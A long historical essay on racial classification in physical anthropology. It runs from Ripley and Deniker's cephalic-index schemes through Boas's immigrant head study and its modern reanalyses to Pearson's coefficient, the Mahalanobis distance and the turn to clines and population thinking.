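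One of Ripley's curves was better evidence than anything Sergi had offered. The cephalic indices of Greeks in Asia Minor had two peaks, at 75 and 88. Ripley suggested that the broad heads belonged to Turks, Armenians and others who had mixed with the Greeks or adopted their language. He may have been right, but he also suspected that hard cradles had changed head shapes in Asia Minor. A difference in how parents put their babies to sleep could produce a second peak without any difference in ancestry.

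### Three races or ten

In 1897 and 1898 Joseph Deniker, librarian of the natural history museum in Paris, published a racial scheme for Europe that differed from Ripley's. In *Deniker's Classification of the Races of Europe* (1899), Ripley found that he and Deniker had independently collected almost the same data. Their figures differed for a few places, such as Denmark, where Deniker gave an average index of about 77 and Ripley preferred Beddoe's 80.5. But Deniker had divided the population into six main and four secondary races, with five races in Italy and four in Norway, not counting the Lapps. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem when repeated analyses of one model produce different lists of features.

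Ripley admitted that such a disagreement might at first shake one's confidence in the attempt to classify Europeans. He rejected this doubt, partly because he considered Deniker too good an anthropologist to go astray and the supporters of three races too eminent to be wrong. He proposed that both sides were right and differed only over the meaning of "race". Deniker had mapped "existing varieties", combinations of traits that a traveller would find in each region. A race in Topinard's sense was an ideal type behind those varieties. To get from varieties to races, Ripley said, one must remove the effects of environment, look for similarities instead of differences, with the help of history and archaeology, and consider which connections are geographically likely.

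Some of Ripley's criticisms of Deniker were fair. In Spain, Deniker had assigned provinces with an average height below 1.65 metres to an "Ibero-Insular" race and taller ones to an "Atlanto-Mediterranean" race, although their people had the same head form and colouring. In Burgundy, he had assigned tall, dark, broad-headed people to an "Adriatic" race native to Bosnia. Ripley thought that good farmland, and perhaps some Teutonic ancestry, adequately explained their height.

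But Ripley's own reduction was hasty. He merged the "Vistulan" race of Poland with the "Oriental" race of Russia, Deniker's two Mediterranean races with each other, the "sub-Nordic" race with the Nordic, and the "sub-Adriatic" with the Adriatic. These four mergers reduced the ten races to six. Ripley wrote that this came "quite near" to three, or more probably three and a half, and that the rest were comparatively simple to dispose of.

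Deniker's definition of race also undermines the reconciliation. In *The Races of Man* (1900), excerpted on the online anthology page *Joseph Deniker, William Z. Ripley* from Theories of Race, he defines a race as a set of physical traits that a real group of people once shared and that are now scattered among several peoples. He was therefore describing the past as well as the present. In one respect he claimed more than Ripley, who denied that his races had ever existed in pure form. If Europeans descend from ten such groups, they do not descend from three, and agreeing on the meaning of "race" would not settle which number is right.

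### What could have counted against them

Deniker's map could be tested as a description, because anyone could visit a region, measure the people and find that the combination of traits he reported was not there. But no measurement could show that 1.65 metres was the wrong height at which to divide Spain, because the cutoff was a choice. His claim about the past was also hard to check, because old skeletons preserve head form and height but almost no evidence of hair and eye colour.

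Ripley's scheme was even harder to refute. Alsace-Lorraine had a persistent population of tall, fairly blond people with broad heads, which the French army doctor René Collignon treated as a possible sub-race. Ripley accepted Collignon's explanation that they came from a cross in which the Teutonic race had supplied the height and the Alpine race the broad heads. That could be true, but the same reasoning accounts for any combination of traits. Sorting people as tall or short, fair or dark, and long-headed or broad-headed gives eight combinations. The Teutonic race can supply tall stature, fair colouring or a long head, the Alpine race a broad head, and the Mediterranean race dark colouring or short stature. Crosses among the three can therefore produce all eight, and Ripley could attribute any that turned up in an unlikely place to environment or chance.

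Ripley reduced Deniker's ten races to three by looking for similarities, but he had no rule for when to stop merging. At the end of the review, he supposes that the two long-headed races might share an African origin, which would leave only two primary forms in Europe, and wonders whether he would then have to deny the unity of the human species.

Ripley could have tested his three races fairly by using them to predict how often each combination of traits would occur in a district nobody had yet studied, and then having someone count. He would have needed to say beforehand how much mixture he expected there, and to accept a bad result as evidence against him. His claim that living conditions do not change the shape of the head was simpler to test, because anthropologists could measure immigrants and their children.

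### Madison Grant

The American conservationist Madison Grant treated the three races as groups of living people. In *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), he kept Ripley's division but called the Teutonic race "Nordic", a term he probably took from Deniker. He argued that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe threatened Nordic dominance in America, and he called for separating and quarantining people he considered unfit. According to Theories of Race, the work of Ripley and Deniker also impressed Adolf Hitler.

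Deniker had never ranked races. Ripley insisted that head shape is evidence of race and not of intelligence, but he closed his chapter on the three races by promising to return to their intellectual differences, on which he thought the social future of Europe largely depended. Grant wanted the United States to select immigrants by types whose traits Ripley had rarely, if ever, found together in one person.

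## Boas's study of immigrants' heads and the dispute over it, 1899 to 2010

Sergi and Ripley both relied on head form staying the same when living conditions change, but neither had measured families who moved. Franz Boas, who taught anthropology at Columbia University, measured such families between 1908 and 1910. He had doubted the cephalic index for years. In 1899 he reviewed Ripley's book and published an essay called "Some Recent Criticism of Physical Anthropology", both in the collection of his papers that Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) put online. He argued in the essay that the index might be very useful in one case and worthless in another. He wrote that measurements "should always have a biological significance" and that without it they lose their value even as descriptions.

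He argued that an accurate measurement can still be uninformative. A high index might reflect ancestry in one village and the way parents put their babies to bed in the next, and measuring more carefully would not reveal which. According to *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, 2003), anthropologists of the time agreed that a good racial marker had to be heritable and to resist the effects of environment and custom. They thought head form met these conditions.

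### 17,821 heads

In March 1908 Boas proposed a study to the US Immigration Commission, which Congress had set up the year before. He estimated that he would need 120,000 people, but he and 13 assistants measured 17,821 immigrants and their children in New York, about 40 per cent of them born in the United States. About 6,000 were East European Jews, whom Boas called Hebrews. The team also measured about 3,000 each of Bohemians, Sicilians and Neapolitans, and smaller numbers of Poles, Scots, and Hungarians and Slovaks. They recorded height, the length and breadth of the head, the width of the face, and colouring.

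Boas wanted to know whether the differences between European types would persist in America, and did not set out to abolish the types themselves. In his final report, the Immigration Commission's *Changes in Bodily Form of Descendants of Immigrants* (1911), he wrote that the types in different parts of Europe show "fundamental differences", and that these follow geography more than nationality, which Ripley would have agreed with. The people of the Alps, for example, were much alike whatever language they spoke.

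Boas mainly compared children of the same group and age born on different sides of the Atlantic. American-born Jewish boys had heads on average 2.2 millimetres longer and 1.8 millimetres narrower than those of Jewish boys born in Europe, which lowered their index by two points. Sicilian heads changed in the opposite direction. American-born Sicilian boys had heads 2.4 millimetres shorter and 0.7 millimetres broader, which raised their index by 1.3 points. The index also rose among Neapolitans and fell among Bohemians.

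These differences don't prove that America caused the change, because the families might have differed from the start. The parents of a fifteen-year-old born in New York had usually emigrated earlier than those of a fifteen-year-old born in Palermo, and perhaps a different sort of person was emigrating by the time the second family left. Boas tried to rule this out by matching children born in Europe in a given year with American-born children whose mothers had left Europe that year, and the difference remained. He also found larger changes in American-born children whose mothers had arrived more than ten years before the birth than in those whose mothers had arrived more recently.

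Boas's best check was to compare children with their own parents. Parent and child differed more in index when the child was born in America. Unlike Sergi with his Roman skulls, Boas knew where his subjects' families came from before he measured them.

Boas concluded that even the most permanent traits of a race can change in new surroundings, and that "the whole bodily and mental make-up of the immigrants may change." He had not measured any mental traits, but he argued that if head form can change, nobody is entitled to assume that less stable traits are fixed. This is a fair reply to people who based claims about character on the permanence of the skull, but it is not evidence that the immigrants' mental traits had changed.

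According to Gravlee and colleagues, the Commission dismissed Boas's conclusions. At least one member, Professor Jeremiah Jenks, disagreed. In a newspaper item called *Developing an American Type*, he described the study as probably the Commission's most interesting and thought the measurements had settled the matter. Some critics blamed careless measuring, while others suggested that many of the children were illegitimate and that Boas had therefore compared them with the wrong fathers. In 1928 Boas answered by publishing his raw data, which filled 504 handwritten pages.

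### Recalculating the averages

Hardly anyone used those pages for the next seventy years. When Gravlee and colleagues had them typed into a computer, they found only 13,836 people, about 4,000 fewer than Boas had reported. Fewer than half were male, although males had been the majority in his count. Gravlee's team could not explain the gap or tell how it might affect the results.

They then calculated the average index of 7,602 people aged 25 or under, adjusting for age and sex. The Neapolitans appear in this data as Central Italians.

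| Group | Born in Europe | Born in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| East European Jewish | 84.61 | 82.94 | −1.67 |
| Scottish | 79.45 | 78.36 | −1.09 |
| Bohemian | 85.92 | 84.97 | −0.95 |
| Hungarian and Slovak | 85.35 | 84.78 | −0.57 |
| Polish | 84.42 | 84.32 | −0.10 |
| Central Italian | 82.06 | 82.96 | +0.90 |
| Sicilian | 78.95 | 80.31 | +1.36 |

In the four largest groups (Jews, Bohemians, Central Italians and Sicilians), chance alone would very rarely produce differences this big. The evidence of a difference is borderline for the Scots and for the Hungarians and Slovaks, and there is none for the Poles, but these three samples were small. With so few Poles, the test had only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the table.

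The Jewish and Central Italian rows are the hardest to reconcile with typology. The two groups' averages differ by about two and a half points among European-born children but by only 0.02 among the American-born. Anyone who measured only the American-born children would have had no reason, on this index, to put the two groups in different types. The Sicilian average also crosses 80, above which Flower classed a skull as broad.

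Gravlee and colleagues also measured how closely children's indices correlated with the average of their two parents' indices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the parents' average predicts the child's index perfectly, and 0 that it does not help predict it. The correlation was 0.643 for children born abroad and 0.431 for those born in the United States. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation among children that goes with differences among their parents, about 41 per cent for those born abroad and 19 per cent for those born in the United States.

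The researchers consider this the strongest evidence that Boas was right. It may be a little weaker than it looks, because they seem to have pooled all seven groups. Putting long-headed Sicilian families and broad-headed Jewish ones in one sample raises the correlation, and the mix of groups differed between the American-born and European-born samples. Their comparison of averages, for instance, included 1,159 Bohemians born in America and only 163 born in Europe. The different mix could therefore explain some of the drop in correlation. Calculating the correlation within each group would show how much, and the data are now available online as *Franz Boas's Immigrant Study* (2019).

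Boas's claim that America had a "strong and increasing effect" was only weakly supported when Gravlee and colleagues tested it. The historian George Stocking thought the increase with time since the mother's arrival was Boas's most crucial evidence. Gravlee and colleagues found a clear trend among the Jewish and Bohemian children, but time since arrival explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in every group. They also had to leave out about 22 per cent of the eligible children because of missing information. The weak relation is not very surprising, because a mother's date of arrival is a crude guide to how her family lived, but it means that Boas's case rests on his other comparisons.

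### Sparks and Jantz's case against Boas

While that article was in press, Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz of the University of Tennessee published *A Reassessment of Human Cranial Plasticity* (2002), which used the same data and concluded that Boas was wrong. Plasticity here means change in a bodily trait caused by the conditions a person grows up in. In his master's thesis, *Reassessment of Cranial Plasticity in Man* (2001), Sparks had called the changes negligible beside the differences between ethnic groups and argued that researchers could use skull measurements as a stand-in for genetic data.

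They had two good arguments. The first was that head measurements are strongly heritable. Sparks and Jantz estimated the heritability of head length at 0.55, head breadth at 0.61 and face breadth at 0.49, so about half of the variation within the sample, or somewhat more, was associated with genetic differences.

Their other argument was about the size of the changes. The biggest change in the table is 1.67 points, among the Jewish children, while European-born Bohemians and Sicilians differ by 6.97 points, about four times as much. Jantz (2004), in *The Meaning and Consequences of Morphological Variation*, makes this comparison with Gravlee and colleagues' own figures and observes that long-headed parents still had long-headed children. He also objects that Boas illustrated the approach to a uniform American type with the two groups that had changed most. This objection is fair, because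 the gap between Jewish and Sicilian children shrinks from 5.66 points among the European-born to 2.63 among the American-born, but the range across all seven groups hardly shrinks, from 6.97 to 6.61.

In HealthDay's *Nature not nurture determines head shape and size*, Sparks said that the differences Boas had found averaged 2 or 3 millimetres. Turner had found that anatomists' measurements could differ by that much just because they started from different points on the forehead. But such errors could have produced Boas's results only if his assistants had measured American-born children differently from European-born ones, with errors in opposite directions for Jews and Sicilians. Boas had taken pains to make his observers' measurements comparable. Two statisticians who criticized his conclusions in 1936 accepted that differences between observers were too small to matter much.

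Later studies of immigrants also give Jantz some support. The American-born children of Mexican, Chinese and Japanese immigrants were taller and heavier than the immigrants, but their cephalic index changed little and in no consistent direction. Jantz is particularly annoyed by modern writers who say Boas showed a broad-headed population becoming long-headed in a single generation, since no group in the table made that change. He thinks the exaggeration probably goes back to Boas, who had announced "far-reaching changes" in head form.

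### Two questions about the same heads

In *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form*, Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard replied that the two teams had largely asked different questions. Gravlee's team had asked whether children born in America differ from those born in Europe, while Sparks and Jantz had asked how much of the variation in head form is associated with birthplace and how much with ancestry.

The data on Jewish children show how both teams could be right. Judging by the published margins of error, about two thirds of these children fall within 3.4 points of the average for their birthplace. The 1.67-point difference between the American-born and European-born averages therefore accounts for only about 6 per cent of all the variation among the children. Someone who wants to trace ancestry could reasonably call this minor. But the average moved by about half of that 3.4-point spread, which would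 be impossible if head form were fixed.

The teams also tested the effect of time differently. Sparks and Jantz counted how long each child had lived in America, whereas Boas had counted how long the mother had been there before the birth. Gravlee and colleagues prefer Boas's measure because much of the head's development happens in the womb. They also doubt Sparks and Jantz's 156 comparisons of same-age children, since many of the samples must have been small and the threshold for significance was strict. Even so, 11 of the comparisons of the index were significant.

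Their most important objection is that Sparks and Jantz treated differences between ethnic groups as genetic and differences between birthplaces as environmental. Sicilian and Jewish immigrants had different ancestors, but they also came from places with different food, diseases and ways of handling babies. Some of the difference between their heads could therefore be environmental, and head measurements alone are not enough to separate genetic and environmental effects.

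The rest of the dispute was about what Boas had believed. Sparks and Jantz attributed to him the view that environment is the main influence on the skull. Gravlee and colleagues answered with passages in which he wrote that differences in head form depend primarily on heredity, that plasticity is probably "strictly limited", and that he did not expect all Europeans to become alike in America. Jantz can quote bolder, earlier passages from 1910, and Boas's critics had reason to complain about those. On the measurements, Sparks and Jantz themselves wrote that the American-born and European-born samples evidently differ.

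The data therefore refute the claim that a population keeps its head form whatever the conditions in which its children grow up. Ripley believed this claim, which is partly why he ranked head form above colouring and height as a test of race. The corresponding test for a pattern in a neural network is to train the network further. Boas's results leave open the possibility that populations differ on average in head form for inherited reasons. The order of the groups stayed much the same in America, with Bohemians at the top and Scots and Sicilians at the bottom, as one would expect if some of the differences were inherited. But an anthropologist who finds an average index of 83 in New York cannot tell whether he has measured Jewish or Central Italian children, and if he knows only a group's average in Europe, he will guess wrong about its average in America.

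### Cradles and wages

Boas never gave a convincing explanation for the changes, though he did consider cradling. East European Jews stopped swaddling and bedding infants in their customary way when they came to America. Binding a baby on its back for long periods puts pressure on the back of its soft skull, which makes the head shorter and broader. Without the cradle, the head should be longer and narrower, as the heads of the American-born Jewish children were.

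Boas eventually rejected this explanation because Sicilian heads had changed too, although Sicilians had not altered how they treated their infants. This is a weak reason, because Sicilian heads had changed in the opposite direction and there was little cause to expect a common explanation. He seems to have remained uneasy about it, because he went on to study Armenians, whom Ripley had named as possible users of head-shaping cradles. In America they too had changed how they raised infants, and their index had also fallen. Jantz thinks Boas never quite acknowledged what this implied.

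Jantz and Logan (2010), in *Why does head form change in children of immigrants?*, used the 1928 data to find the age at which the differences appeared. Among Jewish children, the difference between the American-born and the foreign-born was present before age five and stayed constant afterwards. This is consistent with cradling as the cause, since cradling shapes the head only in infancy. Sicilian children had similar cephalic indices at age five wherever they were born, but the American-born and foreign-born diverged after that. The index fell as children grew up in the other groups, but not in American-born Sicilians. Jantz and Logan concluded that these children had grown up in worse conditions than in Sicily and that their growth had suffered.

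Other evidence supports this. In 1909 southern Italian workers earned an average of $9.61 a week, compared with $13.15 for Jewish workers and $14.37 for native-born whites. American-born Jewish children were one to two centimetres taller than those born in Europe, while American-born Sicilians were very slightly shorter than those born in Sicily. Taller people tend to have longer heads, and almost all of the change in Sicilian heads was in length. Boas noticed the problem with height at the time and wrote to a member of the Commission that Sicilians "should stay away from New York", because conditions there were unhealthy.

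These explanations are plausible but unproven. Boas did not record which infants had slept in which cradles. Anything else that affects the head in its first years, when it grows fastest, could produce the same early difference among Jewish children. Jantz had admitted in his earlier paper that the data could not show whether cradling or early growth was responsible. In that paper he also interpreted the Sicilian figures differently, suggesting that conditions in Sicily had changed.

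If Jantz and Logan are right, Boas was wrong to treat America as one environment acting on everybody. In their account, Jewish and Sicilian heads became more alike because Jewish families had stopped using cradles and Sicilian families were poor. This explanation doesn't support the typologists, who needed a marker that neither custom nor hardship could alter. It also gives more weight to Ripley's suspicion that hard cradles had changed head shapes in Asia Minor.

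### Heritable but not fixed

Sparks and Jantz's heritability figures do not rule out a large effect of the environment on the skull. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a particular population at a particular time that goes with differences in their genes. It does not limit how far the average can move when conditions change for everybody.

Suppose all the babies in a village sleep in the same kind of hard cradle. Their cephalic indices vary only because of their genes, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the heritability of the index is 1, the highest possible value. Then all the parents give up the cradle, and every child's index is 2 points lower than it would have been. The heritability is still 1, because genes account for all the differences among the children, but the average has dropped by more than it did among the Jewish children in New York.

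If only half the parents give up the cradle, the children also differ because of how they slept. Genes contribute 9 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and cradles contribute 1, for a total of 10. The heritability therefore falls to 0.9, even though neither the genes nor the effect of a cradle on a baby's head has changed.

Heritability differed within Boas's own sample. Gravlee and colleagues estimated it from how steeply the children's index rises with their parents', and got about 0.65 for children born abroad and 0.41 for those born in the United States. These figures are rough, partly because parents pass on habits as well as genes. *Evolving a Field*, a paper from January 2026, accuses some researchers in human evolution of still confusing heritability with fixity.

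Jantz, who thinks people have exaggerated Boas's results, has also found large changes in American skulls. He and his colleagues measured 611 skulls of white Americans born between 1850 and 1970. The height of the braincase rose from about 88 to 92 per cent of its overall size, while the breadth of its base fell from about 85 to 82 per cent. The skulls of 422 Black Americans changed similarly, though the change began later. Jantz wrote that changes this large "would astonish Boas", and suggested that the base of the skull had responded to the same improvements in living conditions that made people taller. Migration and intermarriage also altered the American population over that period, so plasticity may not explain all of the change.

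Geneticists have begun to search directly for the genetic variants that affect skull shape. Goovaerts, Hoskens and colleagues (2023), in *Joint multi-ancestry and admixed GWAS*, mapped the outer surface of the head from brain scans of 6,772 American children and tested more than ten million variants for an association with its shape. They found 30 places in the genome associated with head shape and confirmed 20 of them in a second sample of 16,846 people from Britain. Together the 30 variants explained only about 1.3 per cent of the variation in overall shape. Heritability studies attribute more than half of the variation in braincase size to genes, so most of the inherited part probably comes from many variants with very small effects. The results show no sign of a single inherited factor for long or broad heads. Goovaerts and colleagues also see no conflict between high heritability and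 the changes Boas observed, because both genes and environment influence such traits.

*Mapping genetic variants for cranial vault shape in humans* cites a small effect of soft diets on skull shape, but otherwise describes the interaction between genes and environment as almost unexplored. Goovaerts and colleagues' results also don't show how much of the average difference between populations is genetic. Most of the 30 variants had similar effects in people of African and European ancestry. But the researchers had adjusted for ancestry to avoid false associations, and this adjustment makes variants hardest to find when their frequency differs most between populations.

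## How anthropology moved from types to populations, 1920s to 1980

Boas had shown that the average head form of a group can change within a generation. But types might still appear if anthropologists measured more traits and used better statistics. Karl Pearson, who ran a statistical laboratory at University College London, thought the methods were at fault. *The Lives and Afterlives of Skulls* (Clever, 2020) recounts how Pearson attacked anthropologists for relying on a trained eye, small samples and single figures like the cephalic index. He wanted to classify races using formulas, and never doubted that races existed.

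### The coefficient of racial likeness

In the early 1920s Pearson devised a formula for comparing two groups of skulls on many measurements at once, which he called the coefficient of racial likeness. For each measurement, one takes the difference between the two groups' averages, divides it by the standard deviation and squares the result. One then multiplies by a factor that depends on the number of skulls, averages over all the measurements and subtracts 1:

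C = (1/M) × Σ [ nn′/(n + n′) × ((m − m′)/σ)² ] − 1

Here M is the number of measurements, n and n′ are the numbers of skulls in the two groups, m and m′ are the groups' averages for one measurement, and σ is the standard deviation of that measurement. If both groups come from the same population, chance alone makes each term about 1, so C should be close to 0. Pearson's laboratory usually took σ from a single series of about 1,800 Egyptian skulls, assuming that all races vary equally.

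For a given difference between two groups, the coefficient grows with sample size because of the factor nn′/(n + n′). Suppose the averages of two groups differ by half a standard deviation on every measurement. With 20 skulls from each group, the factor is 10 and the coefficient is 10 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5. With 200 from each, the factor is 100 and the coefficient is 24. Pearson (1928), in *Note on standardisation of method of using the coefficient of racial likeness*, considered that a value below 3 probably does not mark a real racial difference, and his scale of likeness ran from 1 to 31. The same two populations could therefore go from indistinguishable to far apart because researchers had measured more skulls.

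Small samples had the opposite effect, making groups look more alike. Pearson's assistant Geoffrey Morant divided 32 Tibetan skulls into two types and found that one of them, from the province of Kham, was close to the Moriori of the South Pacific. He suggested that a "fundamental primitive human type" had once scattered across the globe and survived at its edges. But the size factor is always less than the number of skulls in the smaller group, so some of the likeness may have come from having so few Tibetan skulls.

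The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the mistake to anthropologists in 1936. The coefficient tested whether two samples could have come from the same population. A higher value meant stronger evidence of a difference, but not necessarily a larger difference. It certainly did not mean that two races had separated earlier, as Pearson's laboratory had supposed.

The formula also treated every measurement as independent evidence. A long nose usually goes with a long upper face, since the nose takes up much of it, so the formula would count what is largely one difference twice when a group had long noses. Pearson knew this, but wrote in *On the coefficient of racial likeness* (1926) that allowing for correlations would involve prohibitive labour. Two years later he advised against using highly correlated measurements together.

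### Mahalanobis's distance

P. C. Mahalanobis, a professor at Presidency College in Calcutta, ran into these problems when he compared 200 Anglo-Indian men with Indian castes and tribes. In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (1931), he accepted Pearson's coefficient as a test of whether two groups differ, but not as a measure of how much they differ. He left the sample-size factor out of his own measure, and later versions took account of the correlations. Clever writes that Pearson rejected the new measure. By 1928, however, Pearson had proposed his own correction for sample size, which Mahalanobis welcomed.

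Statisticians now call the result the Mahalanobis distance. It compares the gap between two groups' averages with the variation inside the groups. Its square is

D² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two lists of averages, S is a table of how the measurements vary and vary together within the groups, S⁻¹ is its inverse, and the small T turns a column of numbers into a row. In words, one converts the measurements into uncorrelated ones with a standard deviation of 1 and then takes the ordinary straight-line distance between the averages.

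For two measurements with correlation r, whose averages differ by a and b standard deviations, the formula becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

In a later part of *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, Mahalanobis (1940) found a correlation of 0.63 between nose length and upper face length in adults. With that correlation, if one group averages one standard deviation more than another on both measurements, D² is about 1.2, compared with 2 if the measurements were uncorrelated. If the group instead has longer noses but shorter faces, by the same amounts, D² is about 5.4, because few individuals in either group combine a long nose with a short face.

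*Mahalanobis Distance*, McLachlan's 1999 introduction, relates the distance between two groups to how often their members are misclassified. If the groups are equally common and their measurements follow bell curves, the best possible rule assigns 31 per cent of individuals to the wrong group at a distance of 1, and 16 per cent at a distance of 2.

McLachlan's explanation assumes that there are two distinct groups, as any calculation of D² must. D² measures the distance between the groups but gives no reason for dividing people into them. Suppose an anthropologist takes the men of one town, whose heights follow a single bell curve, and divides them at the average into a "tall race" and a "short race". The averages of the two halves are about 1.6 of the original standard deviations apart. Each half covers only part of the original range, so its standard deviation is only 0.6 times the original.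 Measured in that smaller standard deviation, the distance between the two "races" is about 2.6, more than in either of McLachlan's examples, even though the anthropologist made them by splitting a single population.

The distance can still be useful. Gould (2024) describes in *Measuring Race, Space and the Citizen* how Mahalanobis and the anthropologist D. N. Majumdar applied statistical distance to castes and communities in northern India in the 1940s. Caste membership didn't depend on head measurements, so they could ask how alike two castes were without assuming that either was a natural kind. They were also wary of grand conclusions and, according to *Measuring Hierarchy*, complained in their survey that people often state racial theories more confidently the less evidence they have.

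Pearson's followers were less careful about where their groups came from. In 1932 Morant and the Chinese anthropologist Wu Ding-Liang classified Asian skulls by "purely quantitative methods", but arranged the results under the familiar headings of "Indian" and "Oriental" races. Frank Cleaver, who worked on lower jaws, found no significant difference in 6 of his 136 comparisons, and blamed the method because he had expected the races in those comparisons to be quite distinct. The coefficient did occasionally change somebody's mind. Elisabeth Kitson concluded from it that skulls from western, eastern and southern Africa were not sharply distinct. On the whole, though, Clever is right that the new formulas expressed typology in numbers without overturning it.

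Mahalanobis's Anglo-Indian data also bear on Flower and Ripley's older assumption that a wide spread of measurements was a likely sign of mixture. The Anglo-Indians were of recent mixed descent, and Mahalanobis tried to split the distribution of their head lengths into its component groups. He gave up because a single bell curve nearly always fits a sample of 200 well enough. In 1940 he quoted a review by J. C. Trevor of several such populations. Where the parent groups clearly differed, the mixed population's averages fell between theirs. Its measurements apparently always had a single peak, and their variation was on the whole neither unusually large nor unusually small, so a narrow spread was not evidence of a pure race.

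### Two races in one family

Some anthropologists dealt with the overlap between populations by assigning each individual to a race. Washburn (1963), in *The Study of Race*, recalled that his teachers taught him to divide a population into types and then reconstruct its history from those types. He had studied at Harvard under Earnest Hooton, who trained many of the physical anthropologists in American universities.

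In *Methods of Racial Analysis* (1926), Hooton complained that people spoke of a white race, a Jewish race, a Latin race and an Irish race, and so confused colour, religion, language and geography. He wanted to define races by combinations of inherited bodily traits, preferably traits of no practical use, which he thought would be better evidence of descent. But in *The Indians of Pecos Pueblo* (1930) he sorted skulls from one settlement in New Mexico into types with names like "Pseudo-Negroid", "Pseudo-Australoid" and "Long-faced European", and looked to these types for clues about the peopling of America. Although the "pseudo" was a sensible precaution, these people had lived in the same place for generations, and the method could have put a mother and her son in different types.

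Hooton's student Carleton Coon rewrote Ripley's *The Races of Europe* in 1939. He used many more types than Ripley and illustrated them with photographs of individuals, so men from a single country appeared as specimens of several races. In *The Origin of Races* (1962), he argued that five races had evolved into *Homo sapiens* separately and at different times. Washburn replied that neither the fossil record nor evolutionary theory supported such ancient races.

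The most systematic of the later typologists was Jan Czekanowski, who taught at Lwów, then in Poland. In 1909 he had published his own measure of distance, the average difference between two groups over a set of traits. Clever notes that Czekanowski later found it gave the same results as Pearson's coefficient with much less work. His school also compared individuals with standard types. In its scheme, Europeans were made up of four racial elements, the Nordic, Mediterranean, Armenoid and Lapponoid, and each person inherited one element from each parent. This gave four pure types, with two of the same element, and six mixed types, with two different ones.

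This was a more definite theory than Ripley's, because it predicted how common each type should be. If the Nordic element has a share of 0.5 in a population and the Lapponoid element 0.2, then 25 per cent of people should be pure Nordics (0.5 × 0.5), 4 per cent pure Lapponoids (0.2 × 0.2) and 20 per cent a mixture of the two (2 × 0.5 × 0.2). Anthropologists could compare these predictions with a count, although the count would depend on where they drew the lines between types.

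It also implied that if both parents were Nordic-Lapponoid mixtures, a quarter of their children on average would be pure Nordics and another quarter pure Lapponoids, so two brothers could belong to different pure races. This would require head form, nose, colouring and height to be inherited together, which even Ripley had said rarely happens.

### Washburn's question about causes

Sherwood Washburn set out an alternative in a 1951 essay, *The New Physical Anthropology*. He argued that the old physical anthropology had been mainly a technique of measuring bodies with calipers and classifying the results. He thought the field should instead start from the problem of how evolution had produced human beings and the differences among them, and use whatever technique helped to solve it. He had already tried this approach on rats, reporting in 1947 that when he removed a chewing muscle from newborns,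 the part of the jaw it attaches to failed to develop normally. A typologist could have measured that part of the jaw accurately in hundreds of rats without learning that its development depended on the muscle.

Washburn returned to the subject in November 1962, in the presidential address to the American Anthropological Association that became *The Study of Race*. Anthropologists had described the San of southern Africa, whom he called Bushmen, as a mixture of "Negro" and "Mongoloid". He objected that they had not considered migration routes, numbers of people or how else the mixing could have happened, and that there was no evidence that the San had ever lived outside southern and eastern Africa. He attributed the broad faces of East Asians mainly to large chewing muscles and the bones that anchor them, and saw a superficially similar pattern in the San. If he was right, the two groups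 could look alike because of how their faces are built, without sharing an ancestral stock.

Washburn was equally critical of anthropologists who had given up types for loose stories about adaptation. Several of them explained nose shape as an adaptation to cold. He pointed out that noses in cold climates are narrow in Europe but low in East Asia, and that nobody had shown that either shape helps warm the air. He held that a correlation could suggest a cause, but that researchers then had to test it by experiment.

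He still counted between six and nine races for reconstructing human history, and held that they had formed in the major geographical areas of the Old World. But because populations exchange members and have no sharp boundaries between them, he thought the number depended on the purpose of the classification. When he reviewed existing classifications for the address, he found that almost none had a stated purpose. Ripley and Deniker had argued over whether there were three races or ten, as though one of the numbers had to be correct.

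### Gradients that cross

The anthropologist Frank Livingstone went further in a short 1962 paper, *On the Non-Existence of Human Races*. He argued that human variation consists of clines, which are gradual changes in a trait, or in the frequency of a gene, from one place to the next. The biologist Julian Huxley had introduced the word in 1938. Livingstone was arguing against the belief that the members of each race are very similar and that genetic boundaries separate them from everybody else. The encyclopedia entry *Clines and Continuous Variation* describes this belief as centuries old.

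Ripley's maps had already shown average head form changing gradually across Europe, yet he used them to define three races. Livingstone's main objection to racial divisions was that the gradients of different traits do not coincide. The sickle-cell gene, for instance, is common where malaria has long been common, because it protects carriers against the disease. Its range includes parts of Africa, the Mediterranean, Arabia and India, and does not match any division by skin colour.

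Imagine a square region with a town at each corner. Dark hair becomes more common from north to south, and a certain blood group becomes more common from west to east:

| Town | Dark hair | Blood group |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 20% | 10% |
| North-east | 20% | 30% |
| South-west | 80% | 10% |
| South-east | 80% | 30% |

Classifying by hair puts the two northern towns in one race and the two southern towns in another, while classifying by blood groups the north-western town with the south-western one. Neither classification is mistaken, and better measurement would not make them agree. It is also unclear where to draw either boundary, because the towns in between have intermediate frequencies.

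An anthropologist might use both traits and recognize four races, but every further trait would add more races. If each trait divides the map with one straight boundary, and every boundary crosses all the others at a different point, three traits produce 7 regions and ten produce 56. He can keep the number small only by preferring some traits to others. Sergi, Ripley and Deniker had each done this, but they disagreed about which traits to prefer.

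In a comment published with the paper, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky agreed that there were no sharp boundaries between races. But he maintained that populations with different gene frequencies are racially different, and that how many of them to name is a matter of convenience. He and Livingstone disagreed more about the word "race" than about the facts. Livingstone's argument also allows some gradients to be steeper than others, and oceans, deserts and mountains can make many of them steep in the same place. Geneticists did not begin to quantify how much of human variation lies between populations until 1972.

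### Mayr's contrast and its critics

Many people now describe this change using the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between typological and population thinking. In a 1959 essay, he wrote that a typologist regards the type as real and the variation around it as an illusion, whereas population thinking, which he credited to Darwin, treats variation among individuals as real and the average or type as an abstraction from it. If the men of a village average 1.70 metres, a typologist sees a man of 1.80 metres as a departure from the village's true form, while a population thinker sees 1.70 as a number calculated from the heights of all the men, including his.

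Mayr thought this mattered for biology because natural selection works on differences between individuals. If those differences were only noise around a fixed form, selection could not produce anything new. But he also wrote that most species, including humans, have populations that differ enough on average to count as races. A population thinker could therefore side with either Livingstone or Dobzhansky.

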